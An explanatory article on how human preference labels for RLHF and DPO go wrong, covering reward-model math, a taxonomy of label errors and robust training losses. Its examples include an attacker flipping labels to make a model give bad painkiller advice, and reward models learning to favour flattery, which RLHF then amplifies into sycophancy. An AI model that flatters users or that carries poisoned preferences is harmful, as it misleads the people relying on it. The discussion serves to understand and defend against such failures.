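# How human preference labels go wrong, and why the kind of error matters

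## What a preference label records and how training uses it

Companies that build AI assistants start from a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Prediction alone does not make a good assistant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. The model should be able to recognize the misconception, but it should not assert it half the time. So developers train the model further, and one of the main kinds of data they use is the preference label, a record that a person preferred one of two responses to the same prompt. The person, called an annotator, may be a paid contractor or a user who clicks on the better of two answers. Training on such labels is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

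Preference labels are sometimes wrong. Annotators misclick or favour long answers regardless of content, and an attacker can plant false labels. Two datasets with the same share of wrong labels can still produce very different models because of what each label records and how training uses it.

### From the screen to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is one of the fullest public accounts of how preference labels are collected and used. It describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors using a screening test and gave them detailed instructions. A contractor saw a prompt, usually one that a customer had submitted, and ranked four to nine responses from best to worst. Nine ranked responses contain 36 pairs, so one ranking could yield 36 labels. The contractor had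 not written the prompt and had to guess what the customer wanted. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most of the comparisons.

Other developers ask the question differently. *Lecture 8* of Nathan Lambert's course on RLHF shows several designs, including a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no midpoint, so annotators must favor one response. Nearly everyone then keeps only which response the annotator chose and which the annotator rejected, so "slightly better" and "far better" become the same label.

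The next step is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score. Fitting it requires some rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

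Suppose two explanations of the tides score 2.0 and 0.9. The difference is 1.1, and $\sigma(1.1)$ is about 0.75, so the formula predicts that three labels in four will favour the first explanation. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%. Adding ten points to both scores would change nothing, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

Training runs this in reverse. It starts from the labels and looks for scores that make them likely, by minimising the average of

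$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. A label pulls on the margin with a force equal to one minus the probability that the reward model currently gives to that label. In the tides example, a label for the first explanation pulls the margin up with force 0.25, while a label for the second pulls it down with force 0.75. Three of the former exactly balance one of the latter, and the margin stays at 1.1.

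A dissenting label does no harm by itself. It moves the reward model's predicted preference between the two responses closer to even. But when most pairs have just one label, as in OpenAI's data, labels can't offset each other within a pair. They can only do so across pairs that the reward model treats as similar, and if the wrong labels in such a group all favor the same kind of response, the reward model learns that bias.

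### From the score to the trained model

In the classic pipeline the language model under training, known as the policy, now writes responses to fresh prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The quantity it maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

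The first term is the average score. The second penalizes the policy $\pi_\theta$ for moving away from the model it started as, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy has moved, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The objective includes this penalty because the reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it was trained on.

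Annotators take no part in the reinforcement learning stage. OpenAI's contractors had ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, but the 31,000 prompts used for reinforcement learning had no human labels. The reward model scores every response the policy writes, so whatever it has got wrong carries over into those scores.

Developers can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning, by drawing N responses and keeping the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N, shows why even rare scoring errors matter. Suppose the reward model wildly overrates one response in fifty. A single random draw has a 2% chance of being one of these responses, but 64 independent draws have a 73% chance of including at least one, which best-of-N then selects. Reinforcement learning also searches for high scores, so it has the same risk.

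Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any scoring function $r$, the policy that maximises the objective above has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ is hopeless in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores, so it cancels. Without the part that cancels, the score that the policy implies for a response is

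$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Putting this score into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss, which a developer can compute from the labels and the two models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of labels, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, generates $y$ in response to $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the frozen starting model. $\beta$ has the same role as before.

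Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 6 and lowered that of the rejected one by 5. The margin between their implied scores is 0.1 × (6 + 5) = 1.1, so the implied probability of the label is again 75%. The policy now also acts as a reward model, since its changes in log-probability give a margin for every pair.

Each DPO step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it weights the pair by how badly the policy currently ranks the two. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting, the language model could degenerate. But a pair gets a high weight both when the policy has not yet learned the right answer and when it has learned it but the label is reversed, and nothing in the loss distinguishes the two cases.

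### The assumption of one stable set of scores

Both routes assume that the labels reflect one true scoring function, usually written $r^*$, which nobody can observe. The probability that an annotator prefers one response to another then depends only on the gap between the two responses' true scores, and not on who the annotator is, which response appeared first, or how long the annotator has been working.

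That is a strong claim, and an experiment could test it. If annotators prefer A to B by three to one, and B to C by three to one, the formula implies that they prefer A to C by nine to one. If they tend to pick C over A instead, no set of scores can fit all three preferences.

Lambert thinks the assumption is close to hopeless. He traces it to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that a single number can represent someone's preferences if those preferences meet a few conditions, such as transitivity. He argues that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF. Preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and have many dimensions that the reward model reduces to one.

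Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) take a milder view in *Position*. They break the assumption into three parts: each annotator has a preference, the task captures it, and pooling the answers recovers the true signal. They accept this as a fair approximation when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views, and use an interface that does not distort their answers. Many comparisons in which one response is plainly better probably meet these conditions, but questions about contested values often do not. Even the word "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

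The InstructGPT data fit the milder view better. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of contractors in their training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. If every annotator had a private set of scores, the drop should have been much larger. However, one company had hired all these contractors to follow one set of instructions, which strongly favours shared scores.

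### Four standards for calling a label wrong

The same contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. At that rate, if all pairs were equally hard, a label would match the more popular choice about 84% of the time. Whether the other 16% are errors depends on what a label is supposed to match, and there are at least four candidates.

A teacher might ask an assistant for a cheerful newsletter paragraph on why the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which it isn't. Response A is a charming paragraph that explains the visibility as if the claim were true. Response B points out the mistake and offers a paragraph on what astronauts can see. An annotator who knows the facts but believes that people should get what they ask for picks A. Three of four colleagues who look at the same pair pick B.

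| Standard | What the label has to match | Verdict on the label for A |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator's own considered judgement | What this annotator would choose with time and full information | Right |
| The majority's judgement | What most annotators choose | Wrong, by three votes to two |
| The developer's written criteria | The labelling instructions | Right if helpfulness comes first, wrong if truthfulness does |
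| The facts | What is true of the Great Wall | Wrong |

A split like the one in the third row has occurred in practice. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data for InstructGPT, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because those were what it really cared about. A label for A would have been correct during training and incorrect in the final evaluations.

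Each standard also needs different evidence. Checking a label against the annotator's own judgement means asking the annotator again. Checking it against the majority takes several labels per pair, which most of OpenAI's comparisons lacked. Checking it against the written criteria requires access to them, but Lambert points out that laboratories normally keep them private, and OpenAI later took down the InstructGPT instructions it had published. Facts can settle a label only when the comparison has a factual answer. Lambert's example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, and he describes preferences as what developers use when no right answer exists.

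An error rate therefore means little unless its author states the standard used to judge the labels. Comparing labels with the majority vote doesn't reveal a bias that all annotators share, because the majority has the same bias. It also counts a sincere minority opinion as an error, even though the label is correct by the annotator's own judgement.

### How much developers still use human labels

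Developers now have two alternatives to human labels. The first is AI-generated labels, where a language model compares the two responses, often following written principles. The second is automatically checked rewards, where a program runs the code or compares the answer to a maths problem with the known solution. Developers call training on these rewards reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR).

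Some developers have dropped human preferences from reinforcement learning when a program can check every answer. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers used only RLVR in that stage. Every prompt they used there had a definite correctness check, so they did not need a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA used only RLVR for the smaller Lightning model. In the same release, it used both RLVR and RLHF for the larger Super model, which it also tuned for chat and safety.

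The largest laboratories still collect human preferences, though they disclose little about how many. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the jobs of the company's crowd workers. It states that the later training aims for the values in Claude's constitution, which Anthropic wrote. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the inputs to that model's later training.

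Human labels also enter training less directly. For an earlier model, described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment before giving scores. The reward model learned from two sets of human preferences, HelpSteer3 and a subset of votes from the public comparison site LMArena, and from synthetic safety data. Another approach has one model write a rubric for each prompt and a second model judge responses against it. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), both models are rewarded for predicting which of two responses a preference label favours, so errors in the labels can affect both the rubric and the verdict.

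## Five kinds of failure and what separates them

An error rate is an average over a dataset, so it doesn't show where the wrong labels are. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of responses with one label for each pair. In every pair, one response is better by all four of the standards above, but 200 of the labels are wrong. These errors could have arisen in at least five ways.

- Random flips: annotators now and then hit the wrong button. The chance of a slip is the same whatever the pair contains, so the 200 errors can land anywhere.
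- Systematic bias: a feature of the responses pushes labels in one direction. In 250 of the pairs the worse response flatters the user. Annotators tend to like flattery, and all 200 errors are in those pairs.
- Adversarial labels: someone picks wrong labels in order to change what the trained model does. An attacker who wants bad advice about one brand of painkiller reverses the labels on all 200 pairs that mention it.
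- Context-dependent inconsistency: an annotator would judge the same content differently under another wording, display order, question format or occasion. On 400 pairs the annotator picks whichever response is on the left. The interface orders the responses at random, so about 200 of these labels are wrong.
- Fatigue and low effort: the annotator stops weighing the responses. After 600 pairs the annotator is worn out and settles the last 400 by coin flip, which again gives about 200 wrong labels.

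### Four properties and one function

Four questions distinguish these kinds of failure. Does the chance of an error depend on the content of the pair? Do annotators share the error? Does the error depend on labelling conditions, such as the display order or the hour of the shift? Did someone choose the wrong label to influence the trained model?

All four fit into one function, the probability that a label is reversed:

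$$\varepsilon(q, a, c, g)$$

Here $q$ is the pair (the prompt and both responses), $a$ the annotator, $c$ the conditions and $g$ the attacker's goal, if there is an attacker. The last column of the table shows which of these matter for each kind of failure.

| Kind | Depends on the pair's content? | Do annotators share it? | Depends on conditions? | Did someone choose it? | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
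| Random flip | No | No | No | No | $\varepsilon$, a constant |
| Systematic bias | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | No | $\varepsilon(q)$ |
| Adversarial label | Yes | No | No | Yes | $\varepsilon(q, g)$ |
| Context-dependent inconsistency | Often, through how close the pair is | Sometimes | Yes | No | $\varepsilon(q, a, c)$ |
| Fatigue and low effort | Not by itself | If they work under the same conditions | Usually | No | $\varepsilon(a, c)$ |

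Published models of label errors usually keep fewer arguments. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip probability vary only with the pair. If $p$ is the chance that an annotator would prefer the first response without the error, the recorded label favours it with probability

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon_q)\,p + \varepsilon_q\,(1-p)$$

Li, Kethireddy and Das use the same formula for simulated robots in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and point out that a constant $\varepsilon$ gives ordinary random flips.

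An error can depend on the pair of responses without being a systematic bias. People mix up two nearly equal responses more easily than two very different ones, and those mistakes need not favour any particular feature. They can still do a lot of damage. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed 30% of the labels in a public dataset. One reward model changed its preference on 40% of pairs when the reversed labels were on the pairs with the smallest reward margins, and on 23% when they were on the pairs with the largest margins.

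Xu and colleagues' model covers this kind of error better than it covers bias. They estimate $\varepsilon_q$ from the average length of the two responses, the absolute difference in length, and similar averages and differences for two other measures. Swapping the responses changes none of these numbers. The estimate can therefore rise when the lengths are very unequal, but it can't rise only when the longer response is worse, as it would need to do to represent a bias towards length.

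A reward model's input normally contains no record of who gave the label, on which side the response appeared or how late in the shift it was. Training therefore averages over all of these, and what counts is the average flip probability for a given pair, $\bar\varepsilon(q)$. Rearranging the formula above gives

$$\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1 - 2\bar\varepsilon(q))\,(p - \tfrac12)$$

When $\bar\varepsilon(q)$ is below one half, most labels for such pairs favour the right response. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it most of them favour the wrong response. An overall flip rate of 20% is compatible with all three cases, since $\bar\varepsilon(q)$ can be zero for most pairs and close to one for the rest.

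Theorists also sort errors by what the probability of a flipped label depends on, but they disagree about the names. In Frénay and Verleysen's older scheme, noise "not at random" includes any error whose probability depends on the example's features. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, reserves the same phrase for errors that an adversary chooses. A paper that calls its noise "not at random" could therefore mean that flattery swayed the annotators or that an attacker chose which labels to flip.

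### What the reward model learns

The next table applies this to the 1,000 pairs. It assumes a reward model that can tell the relevant groups apart and learns the more common label in each. Real reward models don't separate such groups cleanly, so the numbers are a guide to direction and rough size.

| Source of the 200 errors | Where they fall | Labels wrong there | Recorded labels the model agrees with | Pairs it ranks correctly |
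|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Everywhere | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Taste for flattery | 250 pairs whose worse response flatters | 80% | 95% | 75% |
| Attacker | 200 pairs about the painkiller | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Picking the left, sides shuffled | Everywhere | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Coin flips, queue shuffled | Everywhere | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Coin flips, one topic last | 400 pairs on that topic | 50% | 80% | About 80% |

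Random flips shrink every margin but don't reverse any. With 20% of labels flipped, the explanation of the tides that won 75% of labels would win 65%, and its margin would fall from 1.1 to about 0.6. Diochnos gives the general argument for yes-or-no classification. A model that is wrong on a share $e$ of cases disagrees with the noisy labels on $0.2 + 0.6e$ of them, which is 20% for a perfect model and 26% for one that is wrong on 10% of cases. With enough data, the model that best fits the noisy labels is therefore still the most accurate one.

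The flattery dataset is much worse than the one with random flips, but a routine check would make it look better. In the 250 affected pairs, four labels in five favour the flattering response, so the reward model scores flattery above whatever made the other response better. A developer who tests the reward model on new labels from the same annotators will find about 95% agreement, against 80% for the dataset with random flips. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), reinforcement learning then makes agreement with users' false beliefs more common whenever such answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring responses.

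*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) uses simulations to compare random label reversals with reversals linked to a feature that has nothing to do with the true preference. The true preference was a weighted sum of features, and the paper measures the angle between the true weights and the weights that a simple linear version of DPO learned. With correct labels, the angle was about 0.15 in both set-ups. With between 10% and 40% of the labels reversed, it averaged 0.383 for random reversals and 0.591 for linked ones. At the same flip rates, linking the reversals to a feature therefore nearly doubled the increase in the angle.

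Some systematic errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports experiments with labels that also grade how strong a preference is. A systematic shift in the grades hardly changed the reward models' performance on two benchmarks. Random labels did more damage. Accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better response higher, fell from 80% with a quarter of the labels random to 53% with all of them random. An annotator who overstates every preference by one grade still ranks the two responses in the same order. A systematic error can mislead a reward model about which response is better only if it favours something that one response has more of than the other.

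The painkiller labels affect the reward model much as the flattery labels do, but the attacker behind them can adapt. If the developer adds a check, the attacker can look for pairs that it misses, while the annotators' liking for flattery won't change. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) makes the same distinction between ordinary annotation errors and attacks that flip a small, carefully selected set of pairs to steer training towards a target policy.

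Diochnos draws the border slightly differently, by who decides which examples the adversary can touch. Suppose the attacker is one of five annotators and the developer assigns pairs at random. The attacker then controls about 20% of the labels on every topic and can't make wrong labels the majority on any of them. In his setting, learning can succeed with enough data even if such an adversary controls almost half of the labels. But an attacker who can choose which 200 pairs to mislabel in the finished dataset can make wrong labels the majority on a whole topic.

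It also matters whether the adversary can change the example as well as its label. If so, an adversary who controls 4.8% of the examples can, in some situations, prevent any method from getting the error below 5%. A user is closer to this case than a contractor is, because the user writes the prompt as well as giving the label.

### When order and scheduling follow content

Picking the left-hand response has the same effect as random flipping only because the interface shuffles the sides. Suppose model A's response is always on the left and model B's on the right, and each model is better in half of the pairs. The annotator still gets about 200 of the 400 pairs wrong, but every error now favours model A. Over the whole dataset, the labels are right on all 500 pairs where A's response is better, but on only 300 of the 500 where B's is. The reward model will probably still rank the clear cases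 correctly, but it gives higher scores to responses that read like model A's, which can decide the ranking in close cases.

The question-and-answer network Stack Exchange accidentally ran something like this experiment. Until August 2009 it listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, then switched to random order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) compares users' choices before and after the change. An older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it came first than when the order was random. Under the old rule, then, users' habit of favouring the top of the page led them to favour older answers. An earlier analysis that pooled all the data had found no significant effect of position.

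Preference datasets can have the same problem. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. The paper suggests that stronger models may have written Response 2 more often, or that the response annotators read last may have made more of an impression. The helpfulness ratings for each response also favor Response 2, 39.3% to 33.9%, but annotators had both responses in front of them when they gave those ratings, so the ratings don't settle which explanation is right. If both are true, the labels exaggerate the stronger models' lead.

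The effect of coin flips depends on which pairs are at that point in the queue, just as the effect of left-hand picks depends on which responses are on the left. If the last 400 pairs are all the medical questions, the labels contain no information about which medical answers are better. The reward model will still score medical answers, and it may base those scores on something superficial, such as length. When Wu reversed half of all labels at random, which amounts to flipping a coin for each, the correlation between a reward model's scores and response length rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

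Randomizing the left-right order within each pair and the order of the tasks takes little effort. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertisements in chatbot answers, did both for its 12 annotators and never showed them the same advertised product or company twice in a row.

### Two hard cases

A tired annotator may start picking the longer response instead of choosing at random. If the longer response is the worse one in half of the last 400 pairs, this annotator also makes 200 errors, starting at the same point in the shift, but all of them favour the longer response. Shuffling the queue spreads these errors over the topics but doesn't cancel them, because nearly every pair has a longer response. Fatigue has caused a systematic bias. Shift planners can prevent it with breaks, but anyone training on the finished labels has to deal with it. Long responses may also add to the problem, since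 they take more effort to judge, as Xu and colleagues note.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a general version of this case. They let the score of a response depend on the annotator's state $s$, which includes mood and attention, so the dataset records an average over states:

$$\bar p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y \mid s) - r(x,y' \mid s)\big)\big]$$

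More labels will average out the effects of annotators' states if the states vary independently and their effects centre on the annotators' stable preference, but not if some state is common and always shifts judgments the same way. Suppose rested annotators prefer a soothing reply to a frank one 40% of the time and strained annotators 70% of the time. If each group provides half of the labels, the soothing reply wins 55% of the time, and collecting a million more labels in the same proportions only makes the estimate of that figure more precise. Shared working conditions can make the problem worse, because annotators under the same strain then err together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present all this as a hypothesis to test and have not measured such a shift in preference labels.

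The other hard case is a paid worker who clicks at random to finish sooner. The worker does this deliberately, but doesn't choose any label for its effect on the model, so the labels aren't adversarial. If the worker handles a random 400 of the 1,000 pairs, the reward model learns what it would learn from random flips. These errors are easier to find than scattered misclicks, because they all come from one account and comparing that worker's labels with other people's would expose them. They are more dangerous when the worker's pairs aren't a random sample. If this is the only annotator who reads Swahili, for example, every Swahili label is random.

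Workers who stop reading may repeat the same answer rather than click at random. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in later batches, with a clear trend for two of the three. In a comparison task, the equivalent would be pressing "left" again and again, so low effort would produce a display-order effect.

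### What other taxonomies sort by

Two published taxonomies partly overlap with this one but sort by other criteria. Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotation responses by how much they reveal about the annotator's values. A non-attitude, which is an answer from someone who has no preference to report, reveals the least. A constructed preference, formed on the spot, reveals something, and a genuine preference reveals the most. Their remaining category, the measurement artifact, covers failures of the task or its execution, such as careless reading. They accept that the categories overlap and assign each response by its main source.

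The left-hand picks and the coin flips fit this scheme well, as artifacts or non-attitudes, but the flattery labels don't. An annotator who likes flattery will probably like it again next week and under different wording, so the labels would pass most of the consistency checks that Ghafouri and colleagues propose and could count as genuine preferences. A consistent attacker's labels would pass too. The scheme covers whether a label reflects a real preference, and a real preference can still be wrong by the developer's criteria or by the facts.

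Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, sort disagreement between annotators by whether it comes from the data, the task or the annotator. Ambiguous text is a data source, fatigue and order effects are task sources, and choosing labels to maximize pay is an annotator source. They also mark each source as systematic or random, because a model can learn to predict only systematic disagreement. This suits their purpose of modeling how different people label the same item. But annotators who all like flattery don't disagree about it, so a taxonomy of disagreement leaves out the bias they share.

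## Random flips

Random flips are the simplest error to analyse because a single number, the flip rate ε, describes them. Researchers can also create them at a chosen rate by reversing labels at random in a public dataset, so many experiments on wrong labels use them.

### What flips do to a preference

Suppose annotators would prefer response A to response B with probability $p$. When the flip rate is the same for every pair, the earlier formula for the share of recorded labels that favour A simplifies to

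$$\tilde p = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the recorded labels favour A 68% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two scores equals the log-odds, so A still scores higher, but the gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75.

Random flips shrink the margins of clear preferences proportionally more than those of close ones. With a flip rate of 20%, no response can win more than 80% of the labels, so no margin can exceed 1.39. A preference that 99% of annotators share has a true margin of 4.6, which shrinks to 1.35. Near an even split, margins keep about 60% of their size.

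Random flips also make the recorded preferences inconsistent with the Bradley-Terry model. If annotators prefer A to B and B to C 80% of the time each, the model implies that they prefer A to C 94% of the time. Flipping 20% of the labels changes these shares to 68%, 68% and 76%. Under the model, two shares of 68% would imply a third of 82%, so no set of scores fits all three exactly.

### The cost in extra labels

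A developer can offset random flips by collecting more labels. Flipping each label with probability $\varepsilon$ multiplies the better response's lead over an even split by $1-2\varepsilon$. The random scatter in an average of $n$ labels shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the developer needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels to keep the same ratio of lead to scatter.

| Flip rate | Labels needed, relative to no flips |
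|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

This rule is accurate for close pairs. Clear pairs need somewhat more labels than it predicts, because flips also add disagreement among labels that would otherwise nearly all agree. When $p$ is 0.8, a majority of five unflipped labels picks A 94% of the time. With 20% of labels flipped, it takes 17 labels to do as well.

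### Why ordinary DPO is still affected

Since the order survives, one might expect DPO to cope if it has enough data. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, prove that it learns the wrong probabilities even with unlimited data. Let $P$ be the probability of preferring A that the policy implies. Averaged over the recorded labels, the DPO loss for this pair is

$$-\tilde p \log P - (1-\tilde p)\log(1-P)$$

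which is smallest at $P = \tilde p$. DPO therefore learns 0.68 where the truth is 0.8. In general it is off by $2\varepsilon\,|p - \tfrac12|$, so the clearest preferences suffer most.

The effect on the policy can be large. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1.39 means that training has multiplied the odds of A against B by about a million compared with the starting model, while a margin of 0.75 means an increase of only about 1,900 times. Flips shrink the margins of close pairs by nearly the same factor, so lowering β would compensate for them, but no single β can also restore the margins of clear pairs.

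The theorem also assumes that labels for the same kind of pair average out, but with finite data a large model can memorise individual labels, including the reversed ones. Liang and colleagues saw signs of this when they used DPO to train Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts with 20% of the labels flipped. They had GPT-4 compare the model's summaries with the dataset's preferred ones. The model won 56.8% of the comparisons after one pass through the data, but only 48.6% after three.

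### Robust DPO

If a developer knows ε, a different loss can undo the shrinkage. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) gives a loss whose average over the flips equals $L_+$, the DPO loss on the correct label. $L_-$ is the DPO loss on the reversed label. The new loss combines the DPO loss on the recorded label, with weight $a$, and the DPO loss on its opposite, with weight $b$.

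With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the recorded label is correct and the new loss is $aL_+ + bL_-$. With probability ε it is wrong and the new loss is $aL_- + bL_+$. The average is

$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon b\big]L_+ + \big[(1-\varepsilon)b + \varepsilon a\big]L_-$$

For this to equal $L_+$, the first bracket must be 1 and the second 0. Solving the two equations gives

$$a = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}, \qquad b = -\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

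With ε = 0.2, the weights are 4/3 and −1/3. Suppose the policy has the right margin of 1.39, so that $L_+$ is 0.223 and $L_-$ is 1.609. A correct label then gives a robust loss of −0.239, and a flipped one gives 2.072. With four correct labels for every flipped one, the average robust loss is 0.223, which equals $L_+$.

The formula becomes simpler with one more step. The loss on the opposite label always equals the loss on the recorded label plus the margin $m$, so the robust loss is

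$$L_{\text{robust}} = L_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m$$

At ε = 0.2, every recorded label, correct or flipped, has 1/3 added to its gradient weight on the margin. A flipped label therefore does more harm than under ordinary DPO, but correct labels outnumber flipped ones, so on balance the addition restores the margin that the flips removed.

The correction doesn't recover the information lost to flips. For a simplified class of policies, and assuming the training responses are varied enough, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as DPO needs without flips. Flips increase the number of labels needed for a majority vote by the same factor.

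The researchers tested robust DPO by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true scores, and they kept only pairs whose scores differed clearly. After they flipped 40% of the labels, standard DPO reached an average score of 0.88, compared with 0.99 on clean labels. Robust DPO reached 0.99 with the flipped labels. These conditions were nearly ideal for the method, since every flip was random and the researchers knew the rate.

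### Label smoothing pulls the other way

Label smoothing is an older remedy. It treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so it also averages the losses on the recorded label and its opposite, but both weights are positive:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{recorded}) + \varepsilon\,L(\text{opposite}) = L_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \varepsilon\, m$$

The margin term in label smoothing has the opposite sign from the one in robust DPO, so label smoothing shrinks margins that the flips have already shrunk. In the running example, it lowers the learned probability from 0.68 to 0.61, as a second round of 20% flips would.

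Label smoothing has the advantage of limiting memorisation. If a pair has only one label, ordinary DPO can keep reducing its loss by widening the margin forever, whereas label smoothing with ε = 0.2 stops widening it at 1.39. Robust DPO also has no stopping point, because its loss on a single label keeps falling as the margin grows. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this problem in their proofs by assuming that the policy's parameters stay within fixed bounds.

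This may explain why smoothing hurt in one film-review experiment and helped in the other. Under DPO, it lowered the average score from 0.88 to 0.83. In the other experiment, which trained a separate reward model on the flipped labels and then used reinforcement learning, smoothing raised the score from 0.78 to 0.87, and the robust correction raised it to 0.94.

### ROPO gives up the strength of a preference

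The method of Liang and colleagues, also called ROPO, does not need to know ε. It adds to the DPO loss a term equal to the probability that the policy gives to the opposite of the recorded label. Averaged over flips, this term is a straight line in $P$:

$$(1-2\varepsilon)(1-2p)\,P + \text{constant}$$

A straight line has its minimum at one end, so the best $P$ is 1 if $p$ is above one half and 0 if it is below. Changing the flip rate ε changes the slope but not which end has the minimum, as long as ε stays below one half.

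The drawback is that a 51% preference and a 99% preference have the same target. Partly for this reason, Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss, whose softer probabilities could help protect minority preferences. In their main experiments, they weight the new term 14 times as heavily as the DPO loss.

The table compares what the policy would learn under each loss from unlimited data when $p$ = 0.8 and ε = 0.2. The last column gives the force of a recorded label that the policy strongly contradicts, scaled so that ordinary DPO's is 1.

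| Loss | Learned probability of A | Force of a strongly contradicted label |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.68 | 1 |
| Label smoothing | 0.61 | 0.8 |
| Robust DPO | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| ROPO's added term alone | 1.00 | Close to 0 |

ROPO also drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. It then generates new responses to the prompts from those pairs and treats the new responses as worse than the original ones. The new loss term makes this filtering more accurate. In the Reddit experiment, 60% of the pairs that ROPO's loss would drop had flipped labels, compared with about 34% for the DPO loss.

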